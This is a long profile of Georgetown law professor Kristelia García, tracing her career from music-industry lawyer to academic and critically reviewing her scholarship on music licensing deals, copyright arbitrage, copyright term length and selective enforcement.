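# Kristelia García: career and scholarship on music copyright and licensing

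## From music industry lawyer to Georgetown professor

Kristelia García is a law professor at Georgetown University in Washington, D.C. She uses economics to study copyright and takes many of her examples from the music business, where she worked as a lawyer and executive before she began to teach. She is Georgetown Law's Leo George Professor of Communications, Entertainment, and New Media, and also its Anne Fleming Research Professor. Her titles do not seem to have changed in 2026, since Georgetown Law's faculty page listed both in March and *Kristelia García*, her author page at the online competition policy publication ProMarket, listed both in July. Georgetown Law's *Spring 2026 Brochure* (2026) also lists her as a faculty advisor to the school's Institute for Technology Law & Policy.

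García's years in the music industry gave her a way to find research questions. In an interview for Georgetown Law's *What I'm Working On* (2024), she described following industry blogs and watching for deals that make her ask, "Why is that happening?" If companies don't behave as the law would lead her to expect, she thinks she may have a paper.

### Education and the music business

García graduated cum laude from Columbia University with a BA in economics in 2000 and earned a JD from Yale Law School in 2003. At Yale she was editor-in-chief of the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology* and held an Olin fellowship, which supports students who work on law and economics. Her interest in both technology law and economics therefore predates her legal practice. These dates, and most of those that follow, come from her spring 2024 CV, Georgetown Law's *Kristelia García*.

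Her first job was not in music. From 2003 to 2006 she was an associate in New York at Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, a firm best known for corporate takeovers. She then moved to Los Angeles and to Quinn Emanuel Urquhart & Sullivan, a litigation firm, where she was an associate until 2008. There, according to her profile at a Colorado research center, Silicon Flatirons' *Kristelia García*, she served as outside counsel to Napster, meaning that she advised the company from a law firm and was not on its own staff. (This was not quite the Napster of legend. The free file-sharing network had shut down in 2001 under pressure from the record labels' lawsuits, and by 2006 the name belonged to a paid subscription service that licensed its music.)

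In 2008 she left law firms for the business side, as Director of Business Development at MySpace Music, the music service of what was then one of the largest social networks. She was in charge of content licensing, which meant getting permission from the owners of songs so that the service could offer them to users. In 2009 she moved to a company that grants such permissions, Universal Music Group, the largest of the record companies. She was a director there and worked on digital strategy until 2012. One of her projects was the digital licensing for Taylor Swift's album *Red*.

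Several of her biographies describe "nearly a decade" in the music industry. The dates on her CV add up to about six years, from 2006 to 2012. The phrase fits only if her time at Wachtell counts too, but *Kristelia García*, the profile on the site of her current law firm, Lex Lumina, places Wachtell before her work in music. The discrepancy is small, and the range of her jobs is probably more informative than their length. She had worked for two services that needed music and for a company that owned a great deal of it.

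### George Washington and Colorado

She began teaching in 2012 in a two-year post at George Washington University Law School, as Frank H. Marks Fellow in Intellectual Property and Visiting Associate Professor. Law schools use such fellowships to give practicing lawyers time to write and some classroom experience before they seek a permanent job. The first paper she wrote while moving into teaching drew on a matter she had learned about at Universal. Also in 2012, she became an affiliated fellow of Yale's Information Society Project, a research center on law and technology, and her CV still listed that affiliation in 2024.

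The University of Colorado Law School hired García as an associate professor in 2014 and gave her tenure in 2020. She stayed until 2023. For all nine years she was also a faculty director at the law school's Silicon Flatirons Center for Law, Technology, and Entrepreneurship, which brings together academics, companies and policymakers, and she ran its work on intellectual property. The center's profile of her is inconsistent about her title, calling her director of the "Intellectual Property Initiative" in one place and of the "Content Initiative" in another.

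Much of that role was bringing together people who work in entertainment and people who study it. At Silicon Flatirons' *Content Conference Innovation and Incentives in the Creative Arts*, she and her colleague Phil Weiser gave the welcome, and the first panel included NBCUniversal's chairman of content distribution and Mark Lemley, an intellectual property scholar at Stanford. Colorado Law's news page, *Kristelia Garcia*, describes two more events. She moderated a panel with HBO and AT&T executives on the legal issues of offering content across several platforms. She also hosted "It's a Barbie World", a conference on intellectual property and gender, with Orly Lobel, who wrote a book on the legal fight between the toymakers Mattel and MGA, and Jennifer Rothman, who wrote one on the right of publicity (a person's right to control the commercial use of their name and likeness).

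At Colorado, she also served on the appointments, admissions and dean search committees, and advised student groups including the Latino Law Students Association and the Sports & Entertainment Law Student Association.

### Georgetown

Georgetown Law hired García as a full professor in 2023. She told the school that a large part of the attraction was "the chance to be closer to the action" on policy and lawmaking in Washington, and that she had always been policy-oriented in her writing. In April 2024, she testified before a House subcommittee on artificial intelligence and intellectual property.

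García next received the Anne Fleming Research Professorship, in 2024. Her CV gives that year under awards, but under academic appointments it lists her in the post since 2004. The earlier year must be a typing error, because in 2004 García was a junior associate at Wachtell and would not join the Georgetown faculty for another nineteen years. The Copyright Society, an association for people who work in copyright, used the Fleming title in a speaker biography that appears with its notice for a September 2024 conference, which fits the later date.

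García's principal title is more recent. On January 15, 2025, Georgetown installed her as the first Leo George professor, along with four other professors in named chairs. The late Leo George, a 1963 graduate of the school and a leader in the telecommunications industry, established the professorship with a group of alumni who work in communications, entertainment and new media. At the ceremony, Dean William M. Treanor read a citation that praised García's scholarship on copyright and economics, her part in congressional hearings, and her engagement with the intellectual life of the school (Georgetown Law, 2025). It also mentioned a faculty retreat talk in which she used a viral TikTok video set to a Fleetwood Mac song. Citations at such ceremonies are complimentary, so this one is better evidence of what the school values in her work than of the work's quality.

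Of García's papers, *Copyright Arbitrage* (2019) has received the most recognition. She uses the term for exploiting differences in copyright's rules to cut costs or raise statutory earnings. The project won a research grant from the Honorable Nancy F. Atlas IP Inn of Court in 2018 and the Jules Milstein Scholarship Award in 2020. *Super-Statutory Contracting* (2020) won the Provost's Faculty Achievement Award in 2021. García also received a Leonardo da Vinci Fellowship Research Grant in 2013 and, for *Facilitating Competition by Remedial Regulation*, a Mark Twain Copyright Fellowship in 2015. She received the Gilbert Goldstein Faculty Research Fellowship in her last year at Colorado and the Fritz Family Fellowship in her second year at Georgetown.

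By the spring of 2024, her CV listed ten law journal articles, three of them co-authored. She was a second vice president of the Society for Economic Research on Copyright Issues and a peer reviewer for the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies*. Reporters had also begun to contact her. Of the seven press pieces she listed from December 2023 to April 2024, five were about AI, including two on *The New York Times*'s dispute with OpenAI and one on AI-generated rewrites of books for sale on Amazon.

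### Teaching and law practice

García's courses have been closely related to her research. At George Washington she taught trademark and unfair competition, along with two seminars, "Artistic Freedom & Control in Copyright" and "Opportunities & Challenges in Digital Copyright". At Colorado she taught copyright, property, trademark, a seminar on the law and economics of copyright, and another called "Content & Platforms". She has also taught copyright and property at Georgetown, where content and platforms became the theme of a Technology Law and Policy Colloquium.

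It is harder to establish what García is teaching now, because Georgetown Law's *Course Offerings* (2026) does not name instructors. Its 2026–2027 curriculum includes two courses that would suit her, Copyright Law and a Technology Law and Policy Colloquium, this time on "The Political Economy of Creativity".

She has also returned to practicing law alongside her professorship. In September 2022, while she was still at Colorado, Lex Lumina (2022) announced that she had joined the firm as of counsel, a title usually given to a lawyer who has a continuing tie to a firm but is neither an associate nor a partner. Rhett Millsaps, the firm's managing member, cited her experience advising music clients. Lex Lumina now lists her as a partner but doesn't give a date for the promotion. She was probably promoted between the spring of 2024, when her CV still had "of counsel", and March 2025, when García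 (2025) posted on Bluesky that she was proud of "my partners" at the firm. She is a member of the California and New York bars.

According to ProMarket, García still consults and represents clients in copyright matters, so she has a professional stake in the field whose rules she proposes to change. This is common among law professors who write about intellectual property, and it does not count against her arguments. However, neither ProMarket nor the firm's profile of her names her clients, so outsiders cannot tell whether they are mostly copyright owners or businesses that need licenses.

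### Who gets paid for a song

A recorded song carries two copyrights. One covers the musical work, meaning the melody and any words. It starts with the songwriter, who often shares it with a music publisher or signs it over. The other covers the sound recording, meaning a particular recorded performance, and usually belongs to a record label. For example, Dolly Parton wrote "I Will Always Love You," and Whitney Houston made the famous recording. When an American AM or FM station plays Houston's version, it owes money for Parton's musical work but nothing for the sound recording, because US law gives performers and labels no right to payment for ordinary radio play, known as a terrestrial performance right. Stations usually get permission to play musical works through collecting organizations, of which the main four are ASCAP, BMI, SESAC and GMR. It can be hard to find out which of them represents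 a song, and when SESAC and GMR joined the other two in a shared database in the fall of 2025, García called it important news for smaller licensees. On streaming services, the sound recording earns money as well as the musical work. If the service works like radio, where the listener does not pick the song, the Copyright Act reserves a portion of the recording's earnings for session musicians, the players hired for a recording who are not its stars. García told Georgetown Law that session musicians often rely on those payments.

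A copyright owner can normally refuse to license a work or name any price. For some uses, Congress has taken that power away with a statutory license, also called a compulsory license, which permits the use on set terms and at a set rate whether or not the owner agrees. A band that wants to release its own version of a song already on the market can use one for the musical work. An internet radio station can use one for sound recordings. An on-demand service such as Spotify can use one for musical works but has to bargain with the labels for their recordings. Even where a statutory license is available, the two sides can make their own deal. Scholars call it private ordering when parties use contract or custom in place of the terms set by law. Swift's label did this when it accepted a lower digital rate in exchange for, among other things, payment when certain radio stations played her songs.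 In her statement of research interests at Georgetown Law, García asks how well the law balances the interests of creators and users, how legal institutions should respond when a policy has unintended bad effects, and what, if anything, to do where private ordering departs from the law. The Swift deal bears on all three questions because the session musicians' share comes out of the digital royalties that the label had agreed to reduce.

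## Studies of private music licensing deals

In her early articles, García examines individual contracts and asks why the parties signed them. Statutory licenses suit this method because their terms are public. If two companies reject those terms and write their own, the differences are evidence of what they cared about.

The deal García has written about most is a June 2012 contract between the radio company Clear Channel (now iHeartMedia) and Big Machine, the small independent label that released Taylor Swift's records.

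### The Clear Channel–Big Machine deal

Labels had spent decades trying to win a terrestrial performance right, which would require ordinary radio stations to pay for playing their recordings. Online, Clear Channel already owed a fee under the statutory license each time it streamed a recording. It paid this fee to SoundExchange, which collects and distributes these royalties. In the 2012 deal, Clear Channel agreed to pay Big Machine for plays on ordinary radio in exchange for a lower rate online. In *Penalty Default Licenses*, García (2014) described this as the first deal to bypass the statutory license for sound recordings. She was surprised that a radio giant would pay a small label for something it could have kept using for free.

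The deal gave Clear Channel more predictable costs as well as a discount. Its statutory bill rose with every song it streamed, and officials reset the rate every few years, but under the deal it paid a share of its revenue. Rebecca Tushnet, a law professor, saw two further advantages when she reviewed García's first article on the deal in 2013 for Jotwell, an online journal in which legal scholars recommend recent work. If listening moved to the internet, the lower digital rate could justify the radio payments. And if Congress made all stations pay labels, Clear Channel could be better off than its competitors.

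Big Machine's reasons are less obvious, because the label may have lost money at first. Besides the radio payments, it stood to gain airtime. A per-play fee gives a broadcaster a reason to play a label's songs less often, and Tushnet thought sharing revenue removed that reason. She expected Big Machine's artists to get more plays and perhaps preferential treatment.

Recalling the deal in 2024, García told Georgetown Law that while she was at Universal, "we worked on negotiating" a terrestrial performance right for Swift herself. In the 2014 article, Big Machine gets the right, although by 2019 García had also written of a royalty for Swift. The difference matters because a payment to a label reaches the singer only if her contract provides for it. The 2014 version is probably more exact about the parties, and it matches Tushnet's summary.

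### What happens to the session musicians' share

Suppose an internet radio service owes $100 in statutory royalties for a recording. Section 114 of the Copyright Act gives $50 to the owner of the recording, usually a label, and $45 to the featured artist. The last $5 is split equally between session musicians and backing singers. This example ignores the running costs that SoundExchange deducts first. The performers' money does not pass through the label.

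This division applies only under the statutory license. In a direct deal, the service pays the label, and the performers get whatever their contracts provide. In an example with invented figures, a deal structured roughly like Big Machine's has the service pay $80 for digital plays and $20 for radio plays. The featured artist's contract gives her half of both payments, while the session musicians and backing singers have no contractual share.

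| Who gets paid | Statutory license | Imaginary direct deal |
|---|---|---|
| Label | $50 | $50 |
| Featured artist | $45 | $50 |
| Session musicians | $2.50 | $0 |
| Backing singers | $2.50 | $0 |

The service still pays $100 and the label still keeps $50, but the star now gets the $5 that used to go to the other performers. Those performers could try to win it back by contract, but Tushnet pointed out that Congress fixed their share by law because it had decided they lacked the bargaining power to get fair pay themselves. A later dispute, which is not one of García's examples, also concerns who shares in direct deals. In 2026, the American Federation of Musicians sued Universal and Warner, alleging that the labels broke a collective bargaining agreement by licensing recordings to two AI companies without paying the musicians involved, according to Law360's *Musicians Say UMG, Warner Stiffed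 Them On AI Licensing*.

In *Private Copyright Reform*, the article Tushnet reviewed, García (2013) treated performers' loss of their statutory share as a serious flaw in such deals. She considered making the statutory license mandatory, which would have ended the problem, but thought private deals were efficient enough to be worth keeping. Instead, she proposed requiring companies that leave the license to still pay performers their statutory shares. She also wanted full disclosure of any private deal used as evidence when a court or agency sets rates.

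Another contract shows why disclosure matters. The music publisher Sony/ATV accepted a low royalty rate from DMX, which supplies background music to shops and restaurants, in return for a large advance. DMX then cited the rate, but not the advance, to the federal court that reviews ASCAP's prices and persuaded it to lower rates across the board, so songwriters outside the deal earned less. Tushnet found both of García's proposals convincing, although she expected companies to object that disclosure would expose their trade secrets.

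### The theory of penalty default licenses

In the 2014 article, García focused on why the two companies signed a deal at all. She attributed the deal to uncertainty and used an idea from contract law to explain how uncertainty led them to sign.

Most default rules in contract law are guesses at what the parties would have wanted. A penalty default is a fallback that lawmakers deliberately make unattractive so that the parties have to negotiate and reveal what they know. The usual example is a carrier that delivers a machine part late but doesn't have to pay for unusual losses it could not have foreseen. A factory that would lose a lot of money from a late delivery therefore has a reason to tell the carrier beforehand, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more.

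García argues that uncertainty turned the statutory license for sound recordings into a penalty, though Congress did not design it as one. Neither Clear Channel nor Big Machine knew whether Congress would create a terrestrial performance right. If it did, Clear Channel would owe new royalties of an unknown amount, and if it didn't, Big Machine would go on earning nothing from radio. They also did not know which digital business models would last, or how much of their income would come to depend on a per-play rate that officials could change. The statutory license protected neither company from these risks, so each had a reason to reveal what it would give up for more certainty. They could trade because Clear Channel cared more about a low, predictable digital rate than about free use of Big Machine's records on the radio, and Big Machine would accept less online in order to get paid for radio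 play.

García calls this uncertainty "bounded". She seems to mean that the companies knew which questions were open and had some idea of the possible answers, so they could put a price on them. The continued availability of the license also helped. If the talks had failed, Clear Channel could have continued under the statutory terms, and it could still use them for every other label.

García concluded from this that some uncertainty, combined with an unattractive fallback, can produce better licenses than a stable statutory rate, and that society benefits as well as the companies. Lawmakers, by contrast, usually assume that a market needs stable rules to be efficient.

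The claim about society is the hardest part of the argument to accept. García acknowledged that private deals have drawbacks and relied on her earlier article to address them, but that article only proposed remedies. Without those remedies, some of the companies' gain may be the session musicians' $5. A year before the theory appeared, Tushnet had warned against treating such deals as proof that free markets work better than statutory licenses. A century of regulation had shaped the companies' bargaining positions, and Clear Channel's discount did not help its internet competitors. Pandora, the largest of them, was paying more than half of its revenue in performance royalties.

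The Big Machine deal shows that companies can leave a statutory license when both prefer to, but one contract can't prove why they left. Uncertainty is a plausible reason, but avoiding payments to performers and gaining an advantage over competitors would have been valuable even if both companies had known exactly what Congress would do. The timing also fits the theory poorly, because the industry had been arguing over terrestrial rights for decades before anyone signed such a deal. García could reply that the doubts about digital business were newer. To settle the matter, a researcher would need to study many negotiations, including failed ones, and check whether direct deals become more common when the law is less certain.

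### Copyright arbitrage

García told Georgetown Law that she has not used specific deals in the same way since her first paper, though she still draws on real-world examples. Her 2019 article *Copyright Arbitrage* collects examples of companies and copyright owners cutting their costs or raising their statutory earnings, often by getting into or out of a legal category. They can also do this by using a rule for a purpose that Congress did not intend. The conduct usually follows the letter of the law, although courts rejected it in some of her examples.

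One example is Pandora's purchase of a small FM station in Rapid City, South Dakota, for $600,000 so that it could claim a lower royalty rate. In 2015, ASCAP, which collects royalties for songwriters and publishers, charged internet services like Pandora about 4 percent of their revenue. Radio stations and internet services that belonged to radio companies paid 1.7 percent. Pandora was open about its motive, and one of its lawyers wrote that at least 16 of the top 20 internet radio services it competed with already had the cheaper terms.

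Another example involves the statutory license for musical works. If a streaming service could not find a song's owner in the Copyright Office's public records, it could file an "address unknown" notice with the Office and use the song anyway. Royalties accrued only once the owner could be identified. The procedure was meant for the occasional song whose owner had disappeared, but between April 2016 and January 2017 Google, Pandora, Spotify, Amazon and others filed more than 25 million notices. García found one from Spotify for "The Window Up Above", by the country star George Jones, who had 84 albums on the service. She did not assume that every notice was filed in bad faith, since publishers often supply incomplete data and there was some evidence that Spotify was setting money aside for owners it could not match.

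García judges whether arbitrage is useful or harmful by its effect on copyright's two aims, which are to encourage people to create works and to give the public access to them. If a maneuver exposes an unjustified difference in how the law treats similar companies, it may be best to leave it alone as a signal to lawmakers. She favors intervention when arbitrage takes money from creators, takes rights from users, or weakens competition.

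By this test, the mass notices look harmful if the accusations of bad faith are right. Pandora's purchase is harder to judge. It drew attention to a real inconsistency, but it also reduced what songwriters earned, and smaller services could not afford to buy a station. The test is a list of considerations that two judges could weigh differently. It also needs a baseline, because arbitrage that lowers payments to creators does harm only if those payments weren't already too high. García concedes this, and notes that many scholars think copyright lasts too long.

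Where arbitrage is harmful, García wants courts to interpret the Copyright Act according to its purpose and Congress to give an agency the power to make rules. The agency could, for example, publish a list of "deadbeat" licensees and suspend them from the statutory license for six months. Antitrust law would be a backup. She doubts that Congress could deal with each case itself, because it works slowly and lobbyists have written much of copyright law. When arbitrage is useful, she sees this slowness as an advantage because it gives the arbitrage time to work.

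### Publishers that leave the collectives

In *Facilitating Competition by Remedial Regulation*, García (2016) studied large music publishers that withdrew their digital rights from collecting organizations such as ASCAP and negotiated for themselves. Two of them obtained nearly twice the collective rate. This could mean that the old rate was too low or that the publishers were using their market power to overcharge. García thought nobody could know the true market rate in such a heavily regulated industry. She worried that the three remaining major publishers could match one another's prices without making the kind of agreement that antitrust law forbids. She concluded that regulation would protect competition better than antitrust, and proposed a statutory license for the public performance of musical works. Owners could petition for an exemption by showing that their market was competitive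 enough.

García was therefore more favorable to private deals in 2014 than in 2016. The two positions can be reconciled because Big Machine was a small label dealing with a very large company, while the publishers were very large themselves.

A later argument by UCLA law professor Doug Lichtman, who thanks García for her comments, suggests a difficulty for her proposal. Lichtman (2024) notes in *The Seesaw Effect* that a streaming service needs permission for both copyrights in a song. Suppose the service can afford $1 in total and pays 80 cents for the copyright whose price the government regulates. If the government cuts that price to 70 cents, the owner of the other copyright can ask for 30 cents instead of 20. Similarly, a cap on what publishers charge could let record labels demand more from on-demand services, which have to negotiate with the labels without a regulated price. The services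 and their customers might then gain little.

### Contracting for more control

Legal scholars distinguish between a property rule, under which an owner can refuse permission or name a price, and a liability rule, under which others may use the work if they pay a price the owner does not set. Robert Merges argued that owners with property rights will set up liability rules for themselves when individual bargaining costs too much, as songwriters did through ASCAP. *Super-Statutory Contracting* (García, 2020) examined deals in which owners instead contracted for more protection than the law gave them. Examples include Big Machine's radio payments and YouTube's Content ID agreement, which lets owners block infringing uploads in advance, while the statute provides only for removal afterwards. García concluded that earlier scholars had overlooked "perceived control", an owner's impression that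 it can grant or withhold permission or name its price. She wants lawmakers and rate-setters to take it into account.

Dotan Oliar, who reviewed the article for Jotwell in 2020, praised the case studies but drew a different lesson from them. If owners can bargain their way out of either kind of rule, he argued, the choice between the two matters less than scholars have supposed. The rule still affects how the parties divide the gains, and therefore how much each will invest before they meet. Oliar would choose the rule mainly for its effect on that investment. An advantage of his standard is that economists can at least try to measure investment. Perceived control is harder to observe, because a contract records the rights an owner obtained, not how much control the owner felt it had.

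### Paying for a place on a playlist

For García's next study of licensing and promotion, *Pay-to-Playlist*, Buccafusco and García (2022) interviewed artists and music professionals in the summer and fall of 2020 about payola, the undisclosed payments that labels make to have their songs played. Federal law requires radio stations to disclose such payments, but the rule does not cover streaming, where labels now pay influencers and independent playlist makers. They concluded that these payments probably do listeners little or no harm, since anyone who dislikes a playlist can easily switch to another. They compared the payments to a cheap lottery that gives independent musicians a chance at an audience they might not otherwise reach. They were more worried about "reverse payola", in which the platform offers promotion to artists who accept a lower royalty, as Spotify did with its Discovery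 Mode. Like Big Machine's deal, Discovery Mode trades less money per play for more exposure, but Spotify does not publish the odds and could change them without telling anyone.

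## Studies of music sales and copyright enforcement

García's articles on licensing deals concern who gets paid for a song. In 2019, she and Justin McCrary, an economist at Columbia Law School, used sales figures to study how long the payments last.

In the United States, copyright in a song normally lasts for the songwriter's life plus 70 years. If the law treats a company as the author, as with work that employees create for their job, the term is usually 95 years from publication. Defenders of long terms say owners need the time to recover their investment. Critics reply that the public pays more, and for longer, for works that someone would have made anyway. In *A Reconsideration of Copyright's Term*, García and McCrary (2019) complained that both sides often argued from impressions. They had music industry sales data previously unavailable to academics.

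### How long recordings earn money

García and McCrary used a sample of 1,200 albums, 120 for each release year from 2008 to 2017. They had physical and digital sales figures for the whole period but streaming counts only for 2016 and 2017. They measured the decline in sales after release using Poisson regression, a standard method for analyzing counts such as copies sold.

Sales of songs from an album fell by about a third in two months and by half in four. After a year, they were at about 20 percent of their starting level, and sales of whole albums had almost stopped. García and McCrary concluded that most recorded music earns most of its lifetime revenue within five to ten years of release, and often much sooner.

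The decline slows over time. If sales had kept halving every four months, they would have been at 12.5 percent after a year, not 20. Small sales can add up over a copyright that lasts 95 years, and the oldest albums in the sample were only about ten years old when the data ended. The conclusion about lifetime revenue therefore assumes that these albums will not find many new listeners later, which is probably true of most albums, but not certain.

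Streams, however, did not drop as sharply as sales, and people streamed songs far more often than they bought them. García and McCrary could not tell how much songs' longer commercial life was worth to copyright owners, because streaming pays so little per play.

García and McCrary returned to the question with James Hicks in *Copyright and Economic Viability* (2020), tracking weekly sales and streaming counts. They found that the typical recording's numbers took only months to fall by half. Subscription streaming was lengthening that period, but even the biggest hits declined quickly, and the pattern held when the researchers estimated weekly revenue. The paper appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, while the first appeared in a law review edited by students, as most American law reviews are.

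Part of the difference between sales and streams comes from how people pay. Someone who bought an album in 2008 and still plays it every week paid only once, while a subscriber with the same habits generates a small royalty every week. Sales figures therefore make it look as if people lose interest in music sooner than they do. As streaming replaces sales, owners will collect more of their money later, so the sales curve for 2008 to 2017 is probably too steep to describe what a new album will earn.

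### What the sales data mean for copyright's length

García and McCrary proposed basing copyright's term on how long the average work stays commercially viable, rather than on the author's lifetime. For music, they suggested five to ten years. In their view, legislators think too much about the rare works that sell for decades and so overprotect the ordinary ones.

At an interest rate of 5 percent, a dollar received in 50 years is worth about 9 cents today, so the last decades of a copyright can add little incentive to make a record. The sales data also suggest that most albums will no longer be earning money by then.

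The average album may not be the right guide, because labels lose money on many albums and make it back on a few. Suppose a label spends $100,000 on each of ten albums. Nine of them earn $60,000 each and then stop selling. The tenth earns $300,000 in its first ten years and $200,000 after that. The label takes in $1.04 million and makes a small profit, but only because of the tenth album's late income. With a ten-year copyright term, it would take in $840,000 and lose money.

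García and McCrary can reasonably reply that if the late income arrives after 30 years, it is worth less than a quarter as much when the label decides what to record, so a label that counted on it would be investing badly. The 2020 finding that hits also fade quickly supports their argument.

But the two copyrights in a song may need different terms. Both studies measured the sales and streams of recordings, and a musical work can outlive its first recording. Dolly Parton released "I Will Always Love You" in 1974, and Whitney Houston released her version in 1992. Under a ten-year term, Parton would have had no right to royalties from Houston's version. Many people would find that unfair, but Parton wrote the song without knowing Houston would record it, so it is hard to argue that she needed those royalties as an incentive.

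García and colleagues acknowledged that their results do not measure copyright's effect on incentives. Sales figures also do not measure what the public would gain from a shorter term. Ending the copyright in a ten-year-old album does little good if nobody wants it, but filmmakers, archives and musicians who sample may want works that no longer sell. Congress could not adopt the proposal without breaking trade commitments, which require at least 50 years of protection for recordings and usually the author's life plus 50 years for musical works.

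### Owners who profit from infringement

Most recordings earn little after a few years but stay under copyright for decades. Sales data can't explain what owners do with their rights during those decades, so García has used case studies. The sample of albums supports estimates about albums in general, but she chose the cases because they contradict what scholars expect of owners. The cases are therefore good evidence that a practice exists, and sometimes of why it exists, but not of how common it is.

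García (2020) argued in *Monetizing Infringement* that some copyright owners encourage infringement because they benefit from it. Scholars and legislators usually assume that infringement costs owners money and that owners want to stop it. Christopher Buccafusco, who worked with García on the playlist study, reviewed the article for Jotwell and described three kinds of benefit.

The simplest benefit copyright owners can get from infringement is income. When a fan uploads a video that contains a label's recording, YouTube's Content ID system can recognize the recording and let the label collect the video's advertising revenue. Some video game developers profit less directly, because a player who pirates a game may still pay for extra levels or characters.

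Infringement can also spare a copyright owner from a worse harm, which García calls remedial infringement. For example, unofficial resellers sell cheap "keys" that unlock a game, but the keys often don't work, and the developer has to deal with the complaints. Several developers have told players to pirate their games instead, since the developers don't get paid either way. The remaining benefit is promotion, as when musicians encourage fans to post videos with their songs in the hope that viewers will stream them.

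García suggests that owners behave this way partly because copyright gives similar rights to people in very different businesses. Technology also changes faster than the law, so an owner may get what benefit it can from an unlicensed use until the law is updated. The public can gain, because a work that its owner doesn't protect is in practice free to use before its copyright expires. But an established company can take this risk more easily than an independent one. Users also can't be sure that a developer who tolerates copying now will still do so next year, or that other developers will tolerate it.

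Some of this may not be infringement. An owner who publicly invites people to copy a work may have given them permission, and a label that collects money through Content ID comes close to licensing the video after the fact. García's argument is strongest for owners who give no clear permission, because they can profit from a use and still sue over it later.

### Film clearance and rights that do not apply

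The copyright owners in *Monetizing Infringement* mostly had rights that they chose not to use. In *The Emperor's New Copyright* (2023), García examined people who make money in copyright's name from rights that the law does not give them. She used two overlapping terms. "Faux copyright" roughly covers claims to a copyright that doesn't exist, and "monetized noninfringement" roughly covers charging for uses that infringe nothing. In one of her examples, a law firm put files on download sites and then threatened to sue the people who downloaded them.

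García thinks these practices depend on one side having more power or information than the other, and on the law being unclear enough to exploit. She objects to income beyond what the statute provides only when it rewards no productive activity, defeats what Congress intended, or worsens inequality in the copyright industries.

García also used Big Machine's radio royalties from Clear Channel, this time as an example of market power creating a private right. She still believed that uncertainty sometimes leads to better licenses, but she now paid more attention to how powerful parties use uncertainty to get rights that others lack.

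People can end up paying for rights that don't apply even if nobody lies. This can happen in film clearance, the practice of getting permission for everything that appears or plays in a film. Suppose a documentary maker is filming in a kitchen and the radio plays a few seconds of a song. Keeping those seconds is probably fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without permission. A license would cost $3,000, and a lawyer puts the chance of losing in court at 5 percent. Statutory damages normally go up to $30,000 per work, so the expected damages are at most $1,500. On these invented figures, the filmmaker should keep the song without buying a license.

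Defending a lawsuit can cost a filmmaker far more than the license, even if the filmmaker wins. According to García, Netflix and Hulu also require independent filmmakers to carry "errors and omissions" insurance, which covers both the filmmaker and the platform against infringement claims, so the filmmaker is not free to take a small legal risk. If the insurance or the license is too expensive, the easiest solution is to cut the scene.

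The habit of paying can then change the law. When courts decide whether a use is fair, they consider whether it deprives the owner of licensing income. As more filmmakers pay for short clips, owners can more easily show that they have a licensing market to lose, so a use that was once fair may stop being fair. García draws on the legal scholar James Gibson, who attributed the spread of unnecessary licenses to vague rules, severe penalties and cautious companies.

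Studios also license "life rights" from the people whose stories they film, although nobody owns the facts of their own life. After the release of *Hustlers*, a woman whose story had inspired the film threatened to sue. She had turned down an offer for her life rights that was reportedly "less than the cost of a Hermes bag". García treats such licenses as payment for a right that doesn't exist. That is true under copyright law, but these contracts often include a promise not to sue for defamation or invasion of privacy, which is valuable to a studio.

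García told Georgetown Law that because of clearance, filmmakers with few resources "can't get anything done". This is probably too strong today, at least for documentaries. Much of her evidence about documentaries comes from a 2004 report by Patricia Aufderheide and Peter Jaszi. In 2005, documentary makers published a statement of best practices in fair use, and insurers later became more willing to cover films that rely on fair use.

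Margaret Chon, a law professor at Seattle University, agreed in her invited response to the article, *The People's Copyright* (2023), that private parties can go too far, but she asked how anyone would draw the line. Clearance looked to her like voluntary licensing, and she asked why anyone should object if filmmakers or musicians choose to give one another more credit or control than the statute requires. She also doubted that YouTube's private rules differ much from its parent company Google shaping public law through lawsuits and lobbying.

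García would worry less about unnecessary licenses if they affected only the companies that buy them, but she argues in her article that they also exclude creators with less money and deprive the public of their work. Researchers can test for these harms in film by asking which scenes and projects people abandoned. The test is harder to apply to another of her examples, songwriting credits for people who did little or no writing, because the loss to the public is less obvious.

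García's proposed remedies include mandatory statutory licenses, amendments to unclear parts of the Copyright Act, required disclosures, and civil liability for people who claim more than copyright gives them. Chon called these proposals excellent but did not want to wait for Congress. Courts already recognize copyright misuse, a defense that can defeat an infringement claim when the owner uses copyright for an improper purpose. Chon would have courts develop this defense into a broader doctrine of "abuse of copyright" and perhaps let victims sue.

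Most of García's remedies would do little for the documentary maker. Nobody in that example makes a false claim or files an abusive lawsuit, and a statutory license could make the filmmaker pay for a use that ought to be free. A clear rule that short background clips need no license would help more, so her call to amend ambiguous provisions is the most promising remedy here.

### Why owners sue some people and not others

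García (2025) argued in *Selective Enforcement* that some copyright owners act against infringers without having suffered an economic loss, while others have lost money and could afford to sue but don't. By this argument, it can be wrong to assume, as people often do, that an owner who sues has lost money, or that one who doesn't sue lost nothing or couldn't afford to.

Her earlier articles contain an example of each. *The Emperor's New Copyright* describes a Twitter user who posted photographs criticizing a private-equity billionaire. A company called Bayside Advisory then registered copyrights in the photographs, asked Twitter to remove them, and subpoenaed Twitter for the user's identity. Bayside denied any association with the billionaire but would not give details of its ownership. Twitter challenged the subpoena, and a federal court threw it out in 2022. García cites the lack of any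 conceivable market harm to Bayside. The game developers who recommended piracy are the opposite case, because they gave up on payment from people playing their games.

Some copyright owners leave enforcement decisions to software. In the abstract for a 2024 University of Pittsburgh talk, *Copyright Enforcement Decision-Making*, García noted that an algorithm may apply its criteria inconsistently and that the criteria may not follow the law. She also asked whether abuses of enforcement by private parties should worry people as much as abuses by the government.

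García sees three useful roles for selectivity. It shows how much owners differ, and therefore how badly a single set of rules can fit them. It lets owners respond to injuries to their dignity and decide what to tolerate, whether or not they have lost money. It also reveals private information that lawmakers can use to improve rights and remedies. An August 2024 draft of García's article listed only dignity and information, so she seems to have decided later to list the differences among owners separately.

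The argument about information is the least convincing, because copyright owners don't have to explain why they don't enforce their rights. A label that ignores a video may like the publicity, may have licensed it quietly, or may never have seen it, so lawmakers can't learn much from its inaction unless they know the reason.

García's argument about dignity needs a way to distinguish understandable grievances from objections to fair criticism. A songwriter who objects when a politician plays her song at a rally has an understandable grievance even if she loses no sales. But people can also feel injured by fair criticism, and the Twitter case shows how someone could use copyright to find a critic.

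García concedes that selective enforcement can be anticompetitive, biased and opaque. An owner could, for instance, sue only its rivals. But she doesn't want to make enforcement mandatory, which she says would create other problems. Trademark owners already face similar pressure, because failing to police a mark can weaken their rights in it. This gives them a reason to threaten people who do no harm.

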